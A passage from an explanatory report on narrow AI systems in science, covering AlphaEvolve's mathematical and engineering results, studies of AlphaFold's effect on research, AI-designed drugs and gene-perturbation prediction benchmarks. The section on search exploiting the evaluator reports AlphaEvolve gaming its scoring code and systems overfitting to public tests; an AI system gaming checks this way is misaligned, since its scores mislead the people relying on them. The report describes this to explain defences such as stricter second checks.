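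AlphaEvolve can also help prove general theorems. In *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) used it on the problem of dividing a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between groups. Existing proofs of how hard it is to get close to the best division depend on a small network called a gadget. A better gadget gives a stronger theorem without changing the rest of the proof. AlphaEvolve found a gadget with 19 points. The previous theorem showed that getting within a factor of 0.9883 of the best answer is intractable, and the new one lowers that figure to 0.987.

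### When the search exploits the evaluator

A search that tries thousands of programs and keeps the highest scores will also keep programs that score highly for the wrong reason. Suppose an evaluator checks that a function never goes below zero between 0 and 1 by calculating it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10π*x*) would pass because it equals zero at all eleven points, even though it is negative everywhere between them.

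Georgiev and colleagues saw this happen several times and called it a "cheating phenomenon". In the first problem they tried, the evaluator estimated areas under a curve numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a very irregular function that exploited errors in the estimate to get impossibly high scores. They wrote that next time they would allow only step functions with fixed-width steps, whose areas a program can calculate exactly.

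Tao writes in *math discovery at scale*, a blog post about the project, that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the checking code. One task was to find polygons in which every corner is equally far from four others. The first evaluator accepted distances that were very nearly equal, so a program could pass by placing many corners almost on top of one another, which makes the distances hardly differ.

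These exploits were easy to notice because the scores were impossible or the shapes were silly. A small false gain on a problem with no known answer would be harder to spot. The best protection is a second, stricter check after the search. For the kissing number, the search minimised the overlap between spheres, and the mathematicians then used a theorem to show that an almost perfect arrangement could be made exact. Nagda and colleagues had AlphaEvolve speed up their evaluator by a factor of 10,000. Because this risked introducing errors, they checked the final gadgets with the original slow program.

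A stricter check is harder to arrange when the goal is good performance on new cases. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, studied four other systems of this type, including the open-source OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. On programming contest problems, the systems received scores on public tests, and the researchers later rescored the programs on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning their public gains did not carry over. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score rose.

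### Google's computers and AI training

Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes several improvements to Google's own systems. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources and had been in use for over a year by May 2025. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future TPU, and engineers checked that the circuit still gave the right answers. Outsiders can't verify the 0.7%, but Google has a strong financial reason to drop a rule that doesn't work, and its engineers can read the code.

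AlphaEvolve also made a kernel used to train Gemini 23% faster. A kernel is a small program for a basic operation on a chip, in this case multiplying large matrices. The company says this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, so the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of that time. AlphaEvolve sped up another important kernel, FlashAttention, by up to 32.5%, and cut the time engineers need to optimize a kernel from weeks to days.

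Gemini is also the language model inside AlphaEvolve, so AlphaEvolve has slightly sped up the training of the model it runs on. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve gets better as its language model improves, so a better Gemini can in turn improve AlphaEvolve. One saving of 1% is far too small to start a runaway process, and people decided to install each change. But it does contribute to building more general AI, and neither AlphaFold nor GraphCast has made a similar contribution.

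Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published that May, lists many more uses.

| Use | Reported result | Support beyond Google's account |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in finding genetic variants | Statement from a director at PacBio, which makes sequencing machines |
| Planning flows in power grids | A neural network finds workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% | None given |
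| Quantum circuits for simulating molecules | 10 times less error than earlier circuits | None given |
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less unnecessary writing to storage | None given |
| Training a large model at the payments company Klarna | Twice as fast | Named customer, no statement |
| Routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient | Named customer, no statement |
| Simulating atoms at the software company Schrödinger | About 4 times as fast | Statement from a technical lead |

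These are company figures, and the post doesn't describe most of the baselines. A large percentage can also be a share of a small total. FM Logistic saves over 15,000 kilometres a year, and if that is the 10.4%, the routes totalled only about 144,000 kilometres. The mathematical results in the same post, such as better bounds for Ramsey numbers, are easier to trust because mathematicians can check the constructions.

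Google has since started selling the system. It offered AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and, according to an update to that post, made it generally available in July 2026. Many more outsiders can now test it on problems for which they already have a good method.

### How much credit the evolution deserves

Outsiders have rebuilt both systems, so the basic method passes the reproduction check. IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, describes a version of FunSearch made for mathematicians. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks and gets good results with freely available models.

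It is less clear which part of the method is responsible for its results. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) reports tests in which DeepMind removed one part of FunSearch at a time. DeepMind ran each version five times on the task of finding a complete admissible set of a certain size.

| Version | Runs that found the complete set |
|---|---|
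| Full FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| Shows the model one earlier program, not two | 1 of 5 |
| Only one island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution, so every sample starts from the original prompt | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton written by people | 0 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to distinguish the first three versions. But the average results were also clearly worse without evolution or the skeleton, so both seem to have mattered.

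Evolution may matter less with newer models. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Independent sampling generates many programs with a language model and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran, and then generates another batch. Neither method favours high-scoring programs during the search. Each had a budget of $20 of language model use per problem, the same as ShinkaEvolve.

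| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

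Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve on four. AlphaEvolve's kissing number result is far better than the others, but evolution alone can't explain this, because ShinkaEvolve also evolves its programs and did worst. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert hints.

How people set up the problem mattered more than which search method they used. For the uncertainty inequality, all the searches improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482 for the same $20. Hints in the prompt also helped. With the expert prompt ShinkaEvolve normally uses for packing circles, all three runs found ShinkaEvolve's best published result, but with a plain prompt only one in three did.

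Pelleriti and colleagues examined the edits made in 121 search runs of 100 rounds each. The most common kind of edit adjusted a number in the program, but structural edits were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines of code added during the runs were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. The best program was typically only six edits away from the starting program in mathematics and four in the programming contests, so most rounds did not contribute to it.

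These studies did not run AlphaEvolve itself, whose search may be less wasteful, but they suggest that a strong language model and a well-designed problem account for most of the success on these benchmarks. The importance of human experts gives advocates of tools some support. But if simple repeated sampling does nearly as well as a complicated search, some of the credit should shift from the fixed procedure to the general model.

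### Whether hybrid systems are tools

In Karnofsky's terms, AlphaEvolve reports and does not execute. It outputs a program, and engineers decide whether to use it. It works only on the task someone gives it, and it stops when the run ends. Novikov and colleagues write that a human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out "How?"

Deciding what to ask for takes a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which scores would lead to valid solutions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), about computing on encrypted data, similarly reports that a programmer with expert guidance wrote the instructions, the first version of the code and the evaluator.

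AlphaEvolve is therefore low in autonomy but much more general than AlphaFold. Aguirre's definition of tool AI allows this combination as long as people keep strict control. AlphaEvolve does not fit von Wendt's proposal for a future of narrow AIs, because it runs on a general language model. Anyone who can build it already has the main component of a general agent. A law against general models would ban AlphaEvolve as it exists now, and an exception for this use would need some way to stop people from using the same models in agents.

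The limits on AlphaEvolve also depend on its users. Georgiev and colleagues, for example, experimented with letting it write programs that themselves call language models, so the programs could do more even though the search loop stayed the same. Users also choose the evaluator. If they choose one that scores programs on how much they speed up AI training, AlphaEvolve is still a tool by every definition above, but its output helps build the systems that opponents of superintelligence want to prevent.

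### What would remain with smaller models

FunSearch could have produced most of its results under a rule that allowed only small or specialised language models. DeepMind used Codey, a fast model tuned for writing code, though built on a general model. The supplement also reports tests with StarCoder, an open model for code with 15 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. StarCoder didn't find the complete admissible set in five runs, but it beat the previous record for the cap set capacity. The supplement gives an estimated cost of $800 to $1,400 for such an experiment on rented computers.

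Results suffered more when DeepMind replaced the language model with random edits from a list of common operations, and they were still clearly worse after more than 50 million programs. The researchers also had to keep adding operations by hand. But the random edits did better than the researchers had expected, which they attributed to the program skeleton and the evolutionary search. For matrix multiplication, a random search without a language model has beaten AlphaTensor on some sizes.

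The evidence for AlphaEvolve is mixed. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less per word of input and 30 times less per word of output. On a fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many requests but was still much cheaper overall, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. Adding some requests to a cheap model sometimes improved an expensive model's results, perhaps by introducing different ideas. On a harder problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

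However, the cheap model in that comparison was general-purpose rather than limited to code. A fairer test would run all 67 problems with a model trained only on code and mathematics. StarCoder's results suggest that such a model would do well when people supply a good skeleton and the missing part is short. It would probably do worse at rewriting hundreds of lines of code or using advanced mathematics, the abilities that distinguish AlphaEvolve from FunSearch.

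## Measuring whether research sped up

A system can be excellent at its task without speeding up the field. The task may be such a small part of the work that doing it instantly saves little time. Researchers may not trust the output enough to skip the experiment it could replace. They may also spend the saved time on harder problems, which is useful but doesn't produce more results.

To measure a tool's effect on research, economists look for a comparison group that the tool hardly affected, because a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from everything else that changes. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in July 2021, for example, during the Covid-19 pandemic and while electron microscopy was improving fast. Suppose annual papers on one group of proteins rise from 100 to 130 after the release, while those on a group that gained little from AlphaFold rise from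 100 to 110. The estimated effect is an 18% increase relative to the comparison group (130/110). This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if paper counts for the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

AlphaFold is a good case for this method because its release was sudden, few people expected it, and everyone knows which task it does.

### Laboratories kept running the experiments

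In July 2021, DeepMind put AlphaFold's code and about 365,000 predicted protein structures online. It added 560,000 structures that December and had released more than 200 million by July 2022. Determining one structure by experiment can cost $100,000 or more, so one might have expected laboratories to do less of it.

Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that laboratories deposited experimental protein structures at about the same rate after AlphaFold's release as before, or slightly faster, and that leading journals kept publishing them. They counted 61,638 structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024, excluding Covid proteins and near-identical structures from the same team.

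Hill and Stein checked whether laboratories were only finishing old projects. Over 60% of the structures from the end of the period came from data collected after AlphaFold's release, so laboratories were also starting new projects. They had not moved to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly either. AlphaFold's average confidence score for the proteins they worked on fell by only one point out of 100.

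The experiments did change. Crystallographers often solve a structure by starting from a model close to the right answer, as Lupas's group did with AlphaFold's prediction. Before AlphaFold's release, they solved just under half of the X-ray structures with no similar predecessor this way, presumably starting from distant relatives. That share rose by 21 percentage points after the release. By early 2024, among such structures solved this way with a named starting model, more than half used an AlphaFold prediction.

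AlphaFold therefore helped with experiments more than it replaced them. The steady total of structures is harder to interpret. Predictions may not be accurate enough to replace experiments, especially when a chemist needs to see a protein with a drug attached. Hill and Stein also suggest that structural biologists, many of them with permanent jobs, may prefer to keep doing the work they trained for. In that case AlphaFold could have saved more money than it has. The total also doesn't show how much work went into each structure.

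### Research moved towards newly covered proteins

To measure the effect on the rest of biology, Hill and Stein compared proteins instead of researchers. They used a database of 546,646 important proteins, whose expert curators link each one to the significant papers about it. Only 8% of these proteins had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. AlphaFold's predictions added little for those proteins, but often provided the first detailed structure anyone had seen for the other 92%.

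One paper in the database shows how a prediction can help. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had found that a protein called Bouncer, on the surface of zebrafish eggs, is essential for fertilisation, but her laboratory didn't know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. The prediction led Pauli's team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins together recognise Bouncer, and their experiments confirmed it.

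Hill and Stein compared the years from 2022 to 2024 with 2017 to 2021, leaving out papers about determining structures. They compared growth rates because the proteins that already had structures had received, on average, at least nine times as many papers as the newly covered ones. Growth rates in the two groups had been similar before the release. Research on the newly covered proteins rose by 16–25% relative to the others, and by 2024 the gap was 35–40%.

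These are relative gains. The regression results also give the change within each group, and the number of papers per year fell in both.

| How Hill and Stein counted papers | Proteins that already had structures | Newly covered proteins | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every protein a paper is linked to | Fell to 61% of the earlier rate | Fell to 71% | 16% |
| Each paper divided among its proteins | Fell to 61% | Fell to 74% | 22% |
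| Only papers about a single protein | Fell to 62% | Fell to 77% | 25% |

The fall may be mostly due to the time curators take to add recent papers to the records. But it means the 16–25% figure measures a change in what biologists study. It doesn't show that they produced more research in total, and they could have shifted some of their attention to newly covered proteins from the others.

The result held up well when Hill and Stein varied the method. A protein without a solved structure may still have a related protein with one, so they tried counting proteins as solved if even a distantly related protein was. The relative gain shrank to 7–17%. Adding the Covid proteins made no noticeable difference. They also compared very short proteins, for which DeepMind made no predictions, with slightly longer ones, for which it did. Research on the longer ones grew far more, but the estimate for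 2024 ranged from 2 to 200 times, so this test supports only the direction of the effect.

The evidence that AlphaFold caused the shift is the weakest part of the argument. As expected, papers about newly covered proteins cited AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers about other proteins. But only about 2% of all the papers cited it by 2024, far too few to account directly for a gap of 35–40%. Hill and Stein think many users fail to cite it. Some researchers may also have used AlphaFold indirectly, by following up a colleague's work.

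Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found a similar shift in a different set of papers. They used a language model to identify about 248,000 papers that drew on structural knowledge. The share of these about genes without an experimental structure had been falling for years, but by 2025 it was 5.6 percentage points above that trend. Papers that didn't use structural knowledge showed no comparable change, which makes a general shift in biology a less likely explanation.

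### No detectable rise in early drug research

An early step in finding a drug is to test which small molecules bind to the protein it should act on. Hill and Stein used ChEMBL, a public database of such tests, to see whether chemists had begun testing more molecules on the newly covered proteins. They estimated a relative increase of 2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%. Hill and Stein could therefore have missed a gain as large as the average one in basic research. ChEMBL also lacks the many tests that companies keep secret.

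If there really was no increase, Hill and Stein think the more likely reason is that a structure is not enough to start a drug project. Companies also want to know what the protein does and whether changing its behaviour would treat a disease, and finding out takes years of work on cells and animals. Papers on how the newly covered proteins relate to disease have increased relative to papers on the others, so drug research may follow. Hill and Stein doubt that structural biologists had already solved the structures of all the proteins useful for drugs. They cite an estimate that drugs could target as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

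### Why AlphaFold's users look much more productive

A study published five months earlier seems to contradict the flat total. In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) tracked researchers before and after they first cited AlphaFold and compared them with similar structural biologists who hadn't cited it. The study came from the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that advises governments on innovation policy.

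| Change relative to other structural biologists | Individual researchers | Whole laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental structures deposited | +45% | +27% |
| First structures of a protein | +49% | +44% |
| Papers published | +2.5% | +5.1% |
| Citations in patents | +23% | +34% |
| Citations in clinical articles | No significant change | No significant change |

Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely as other papers to be cited in a clinical article, but the researchers and laboratories behind them saw no significant gain.

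AlphaFold users can produce more structures while the field's total stays nearly flat if they account for a small part of that total. Sun and colleagues found that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers citing AlphaFold. Suppose that is the users' share, and that the field would have produced 1,000 structures without AlphaFold.

| | AlphaFold users | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
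| Without AlphaFold | 151 | 849 | 1,000 |
| With AlphaFold, if the whole gain is extra output | 219 | 849 | 1,068 |
| With AlphaFold, if the total doesn't change | 205 | 795 | 1,000 |

In the last two rows, users account for 20.5% of the structures and have gained 45% relative to everyone else. In the middle row, AlphaFold caused the whole gain, yet the field's output rose by only 7%. An increase of that size over three years would be hard to notice, and it would be compatible with Hill and Stein's finding that the rate was steady or slightly higher.

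Whether the gain shows up in the total depends on the users' share of structures. If they produced half of all structures, the same gain would raise the total by 18%, which should be visible. Their true share may well be above 20.5%, because Ampudia Vicente and Richardson count researchers as users from their first citation of AlphaFold onwards, even if they never cite it again.

Displacement or selection could explain the last row of the table. Laboratories compete for grants, staff and time on expensive equipment, so when AlphaFold users solve more structures, other laboratories may solve fewer. Selection is possible because laboratories that were about to solve more structures anyway had the most reason to start using AlphaFold. They may even have cited it because they had used it to finish a structure.

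To reduce selection, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers by field, location and publication record, and looked at changes within each person's work. They also studied people who had adopted other prominent new methods in structural biology, both AI and non-AI. If ambitious researchers adopt whatever is new, these people should also have deposited more structures, but most of the groups showed no significant increase. This is good evidence against the simplest form of selection, but it can't rule out that AlphaFold attracted people who were already working on a difficult structure.

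The 2.5% rise in papers is the least secure result. When Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tested AlphaFold adoption dates earlier than the real ones, they still found an effect on paper counts, so part of the rise probably reflects an existing trend. Patent citations rose similarly for other new methods, which suggests that good new methods in general attract patent citations.

DeepMind summarised the study in its account of AlphaFold's first five years. It reported the increase of "over 40%" in novel experimental structures and the doubled chance of a clinical citation, but left out the 2.5% figure for papers and the lack of any clinical gain for the researchers themselves. DeepMind also called the analysis independent without mentioning that it had supported the work. On its *AI in Science* page, the Innovation Growth Lab acknowledges the support, says it kept full control, and describes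 the findings as "not conclusive".

### Whether experiments became more adventurous

Even though the total stayed flat, AlphaFold could have improved science by helping laboratories explore less familiar proteins. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that AlphaFold users' structures were less similar to known ones. Sun and colleagues found signs of a shift toward less familiar proteins across the field. The share of projects on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the earlier trend.

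Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts confidently. After the release, proteins with full coverage received 41% more new structures than they would have with no coverage. But the increase came from studies of proteins that already had structures, for instance to see them in a new shape or with a drug attached. The number of proteins getting their first structure didn't rise. Structures from new protein families fell by 49%, and those with new folds by 62%.

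The 41% figure is also a relative effect, so it doesn't measure growth in the field's output. Few proteins have almost no confident coverage, and the difference between the best-covered and worst-covered quarters of proteins was 14%.

The two studies address different questions. Sun and colleagues track a trend over time, which other changes after 2021 could also have affected. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins in the same years, but AlphaFold tends to give lower-confidence predictions for proteins that are hard to study, and research on those proteins may have changed differently even without AlphaFold. They allowed for many such differences, but their test with a made-up release date in 2016 showed that part of the decline in first structures had begun before AlphaFold. Nobody has yet settled which account is right.

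The disagreement matters for future AI systems because they will be trained on the structures that laboratories produce now. Repeat studies supply examples of proteins changing shape and binding drugs, two things AlphaFold handles badly. If laboratories neglect unfamiliar protein families, later systems will have fewer examples of them to train on.

### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

No drug discovered or designed with AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, with a decision due in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, used machine learning alongside physics-based simulations. Other AI candidates have failed, including one in phase 1 trials and one in phase 2.

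Rentosertib has the strongest published trial result of any drug for which AI clearly did much of the early work. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a usually fatal disease that scars the lungs. One AI program identified the protein to target, and another proposed molecules to block it. The company says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for preclinical safety studies.

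Xu and colleagues reported the phase 2a trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Seventy-one patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, though somewhat more common at the higher doses. The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. That volume rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 in the placebo group. This is encouraging, but each group had only 17 or 18 patients, and the uncertainty ranges of the two averages overlap. A larger and longer trial would be needed to show whether the drug works.

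Isomorphic Labs is further behind. When it announced $5 billion in new funding on 17 November, it described good preclinical results in cancer and immunology but had not yet started human trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). In February, it had reported that its drug design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of unfamiliar proteins and ligands. The company also combines its models with AI agents that reason about biology, so the system is no longer purely a set of narrow predictors.

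The lack of approvals is weak evidence against AI tools, because too little time has passed. According to the tracker, phase 1 typically takes several months, phase 2 up to two years and phase 3 one to four years. Designing drugs faster doesn't shorten any of these phases. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25–30% the third, so only 6 or 7 of every 100 that enter trials get through all three. AI would speed up medicine mainly by raising those rates, and too few trials have been completed to tell whether it does.

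Richardson (2026), in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, gives two reasons why AlphaFold has not greatly boosted applied research. Five years may be too short, and the system handles only a narrow part of the work. Richardson expects more flexible tools that connect several steps to have bigger effects, and advises against calling AI's impact on science a "revolution" yet.

### Individual gains and a narrower range of topics

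AlphaFold is a single, unusually successful system. Hao and colleagues studied AI use across the natural sciences in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026). They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and applied it to 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier.

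These gaps are far too large to be the effect of AI alone. Scientists in large, well-funded groups are more likely to use AI, and they would publish more anyway. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson followed the same researchers before and after they started using AlphaFold, and found that the researchers' publications rose by only 2.5%. The studies cover different tools and fields, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

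Hao and colleagues also looked at science as a whole, and found that research using AI covered a range of topics 4.63% narrower than research that didn't. To measure this, they represented papers as points in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and compared how widely the points were spread. Papers that built on the same AI study were also 22% less likely to engage with one another. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data, so it automates established fields more than it opens new ones.

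Hill and Stein found the reverse for AlphaFold, whose release was followed by more attention to neglected proteins. To explain both results, Sun and colleagues suggest that a tool encourages exploration if it adds the most information where little is known, but concentrates research if it works best where data is already plentiful. AlphaFold gave biologists a usable first structure for hundreds of thousands of proteins that had none. Many other AI tools are useful only to scientists who already have a large dataset. If this is right, the effect on science depends on the particular tool, and AlphaFold's record doesn't reliably predict the effects of others.

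### The MIT study that disappeared

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which for six months seemed to provide much better evidence. The paper described a large American company that gave 1,018 of its scientists an AI system for proposing new materials, with teams receiving it in random order. It reported that scientists with the system discovered 44% more materials, and that patent filings rose by 39% and new product prototypes by 17%.

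The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor publicly praised the work. In early 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials research told them of doubts about it, and they took the matter to the university. After an internal review, MIT announced in May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the public archive where it had appeared and from the journal considering it. MIT didn't publish details of its review, citing student privacy.

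Unlike the AlphaFold studies, the paper had appeared to randomize when scientists got the AI system and to follow the results from proposed materials to products. Random timing would have dealt with selection bias, because neither the scientists nor their managers would have chosen who got the system first. Following the results through to products made it seem that a narrow system could speed up a whole industrial laboratory. That system was supposedly a network trained on known materials, much like GNoME, which made the paper especially useful to advocates of AI tools.

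None of the withdrawn paper's figures can now count as evidence, including less welcome ones such as the claim that the best scientists gained far more than the rest. The withdrawal doesn't show that AI fails to help materials laboratories. To find out whether it helps, a company would have to actually run the experiment, by giving the system to randomly chosen teams and waiting long enough to count the products.

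## Finding which scientific problems a narrow system can solve

The problems that AlphaFold, GraphCast and AlphaDev solved had three things in common. People had fixed the question in advance, answers could be scored clearly, and the system had plenty to learn from, whether data, a simulator that generates data, or an automatic check on each attempt. The sufficiency claim depends on how many important problems meet these conditions or could be made to meet them.

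Hassabis uses similar criteria. In his conversation with Manyika, he said that a problem should ideally have both data and a simulator, and that the objective could be, for example, to minimise the energy of a natural system. His other criterion, a space of possible answers too large to search by brute force, has more to do with whether a problem needs AI than with whether AI can solve it. DeepMind also looks for "root node" problems, whose solutions open up new branches of research.

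The table shows where each system's question, score and learning material came from.

| System | Question and score | What it learned from | Who supplied these |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | What shape does a protein have? Scored by distance from the experimental structure | About 150,000 known structures | Biologists, with CASP's organisers running the blind test |
| GNoME | Which crystals are stable? Scored by calculated energy | 69,000 crystals, then its own DFT results | The physicists and chemists behind DFT and the Materials Project |
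| GraphCast | What will the weather be in six hours? Scored by error against ERA5 | 39 years of ERA5 | ECMWF and the weather services that made the observations |
| AlphaDev | Which short program sorts fastest? Scored by correctness and by length or speed | Tests of its own attempts | DeepMind's engineers, who wrote the tests and the rules of the game |
| AlphaEvolve | Any question with an evaluator | Text used to train its language model, then scores | The user, who writes the evaluator and a starting program |

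People chose every question and decided what would count as a good answer. GNoME's calculated energies showed that a clear score is not enough unless it measures what researchers want to know.

### What AlphaFold's data cost

Hill and Stein count around 130,000 unique protein structures in the public archive, from experiments since the early 1970s. At roughly $100,000 each, the structures cost about $13 billion in total, or about $260 million a year for 50 years.

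The cost per structure in this estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude. The total includes structures that came too late for AlphaFold's training and leaves out the cost of the sequence databases that AlphaFold searches. But the estimate shows that AlphaFold was cheap to build only because other people had already paid for the data. Biologists wanted to understand particular proteins, not train an AI, and the archive grew as a by-product.

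Few fields have anything similar. Weather forecasting has ERA5, and mathematics and software can often use automatic checks instead of data. Materials science has DFT as a simulator, but far fewer records of what happens when chemists try to make a predicted crystal. In some fields nobody can simply buy the data. The Scientific American opinion article *Don’t Panic. AI Isn’t Coming to End Scientific Exploration* gives the example of dark matter, the unidentified substance that makes up most of the universe's matter. An AI system can't work out what dark matter is by logic alone, so physicists must first build detectors that observe it.

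Cell biologists are now trying to build a store of data on purpose. In October 2026, Biohub, a research organisation in California, announced a $1.8 billion programme of open data for AI models of cells. According to Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026), the money breaks down as follows:

| Funder | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million, mostly for new measuring technology |
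| US Department of Energy | Over $500 million across five years, including computing |
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million together |
| US National Institutes of Health | Datasets and other resources from over $500 million of earlier spending |

The new money is therefore about $1.3 billion, a tenth of the estimate for protein structures. Each dollar may buy more data, because one modern experiment can measure hundreds of thousands of cells. It is hard to say whether the money will be enough, since nobody knows how much data the problem needs.

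### Predicting how cells respond to genetic changes

When a gene is active, the cell copies it into RNA, so biologists can measure the activity of thousands of genes by counting RNA molecules. They can also use CRISPR, a technology for targeting chosen genes, to turn one gene up or down and see how the others respond. Such a change is called a perturbation. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and so about 200 million possible pairs of genes, and the response can differ between cell types. Biologists could use a program that predicted the responses to decide which experiments were worth running. Hassabis has wanted to build such a "virtual cell" for more than twenty years.

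The problem seems to meet the three conditions. The question is clear, experiments provide answers to score predictions against, and researchers have data on many millions of cells. Several groups have used such data to train foundation models, large networks that users can adapt to particular tasks.

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models. In the first test, the models predicted the effect of turning up two genes together. They were trained on the effects of turning up 100 single genes and 62 pairs, then predicted the effects of another 62 pairs. The baseline added the two single-gene effects. If gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 1 unit on a logarithmic scale and gene B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts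 a rise of 1.5 for the pair. All seven models had larger errors than this baseline.

Adding the effects isn't always right, because genes can interact. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 cases where the result differed clearly from the sum, among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. None of the seven models found these cases better than a baseline that always predicts no change, even though this is where a complex model ought to be most useful.

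The second test used single genes whose perturbations were missing from the training data. None of the deep-learning models in this test consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average response to the perturbations in the training data. The study used only four datasets, all from cancer cells. But the researchers had asked the models' makers to review their code, so the comparison is less likely to have been badly run.

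A linear model trained on perturbations in a different cell line consistently beat all the other methods. Training on general collections of single-cell data helped very little, which suggests that the foundation models had plenty of data but too little of the right kind. AlphaFold learned from solved examples of its own task, whereas a catalogue of cells in their normal state contains few examples of what happens when a gene is turned down.

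#### The dispute over how to score predictions

*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* attributes the models' poor results to the metrics rather than the models. It tested 13 metrics on 14 datasets and found that common ones, including mean squared error, often failed to separate good predictions from uninformative ones. On well-calibrated metrics, deep learning beat the average and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive one too.

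A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose turning down a gene changes 30 of 10,000 measured genes by 1 unit each. A prediction of no change has a total squared error of 30. A model that predicts all 30 changes exactly but is off by 0.06 on each of the other 9,970 genes has a total of about 36, so it scores worse even though it correctly predicts every change the biologist wanted to know about.

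The difficulty of the test cases also matters. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* covers nine datasets and finds that simple baselines nearly solve about 40% of the evaluations, while others contain real effects that the baselines miss. Averaging all the evaluations can hide progress on the harder ones. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that the matter is still undecided.

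New models have not ended the dispute. *OCCAM* (November 2026) presented a model that told perturbations apart better than every rival, including the simple baselines, but came first in only 5 of 12 comparisons overall. On stem cells, that model and the other four deep-learning models made errors in gene activity more than ten times as large as those of a baseline that assumed no change. In *The Delta Gap* (November 2026), a simple linear baseline beat every deep-learning variant on a standard dataset. *VCBench* (2026) found simple reference models competitive at predicting the effects of new gene pairs.

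#### Results from a blind contest

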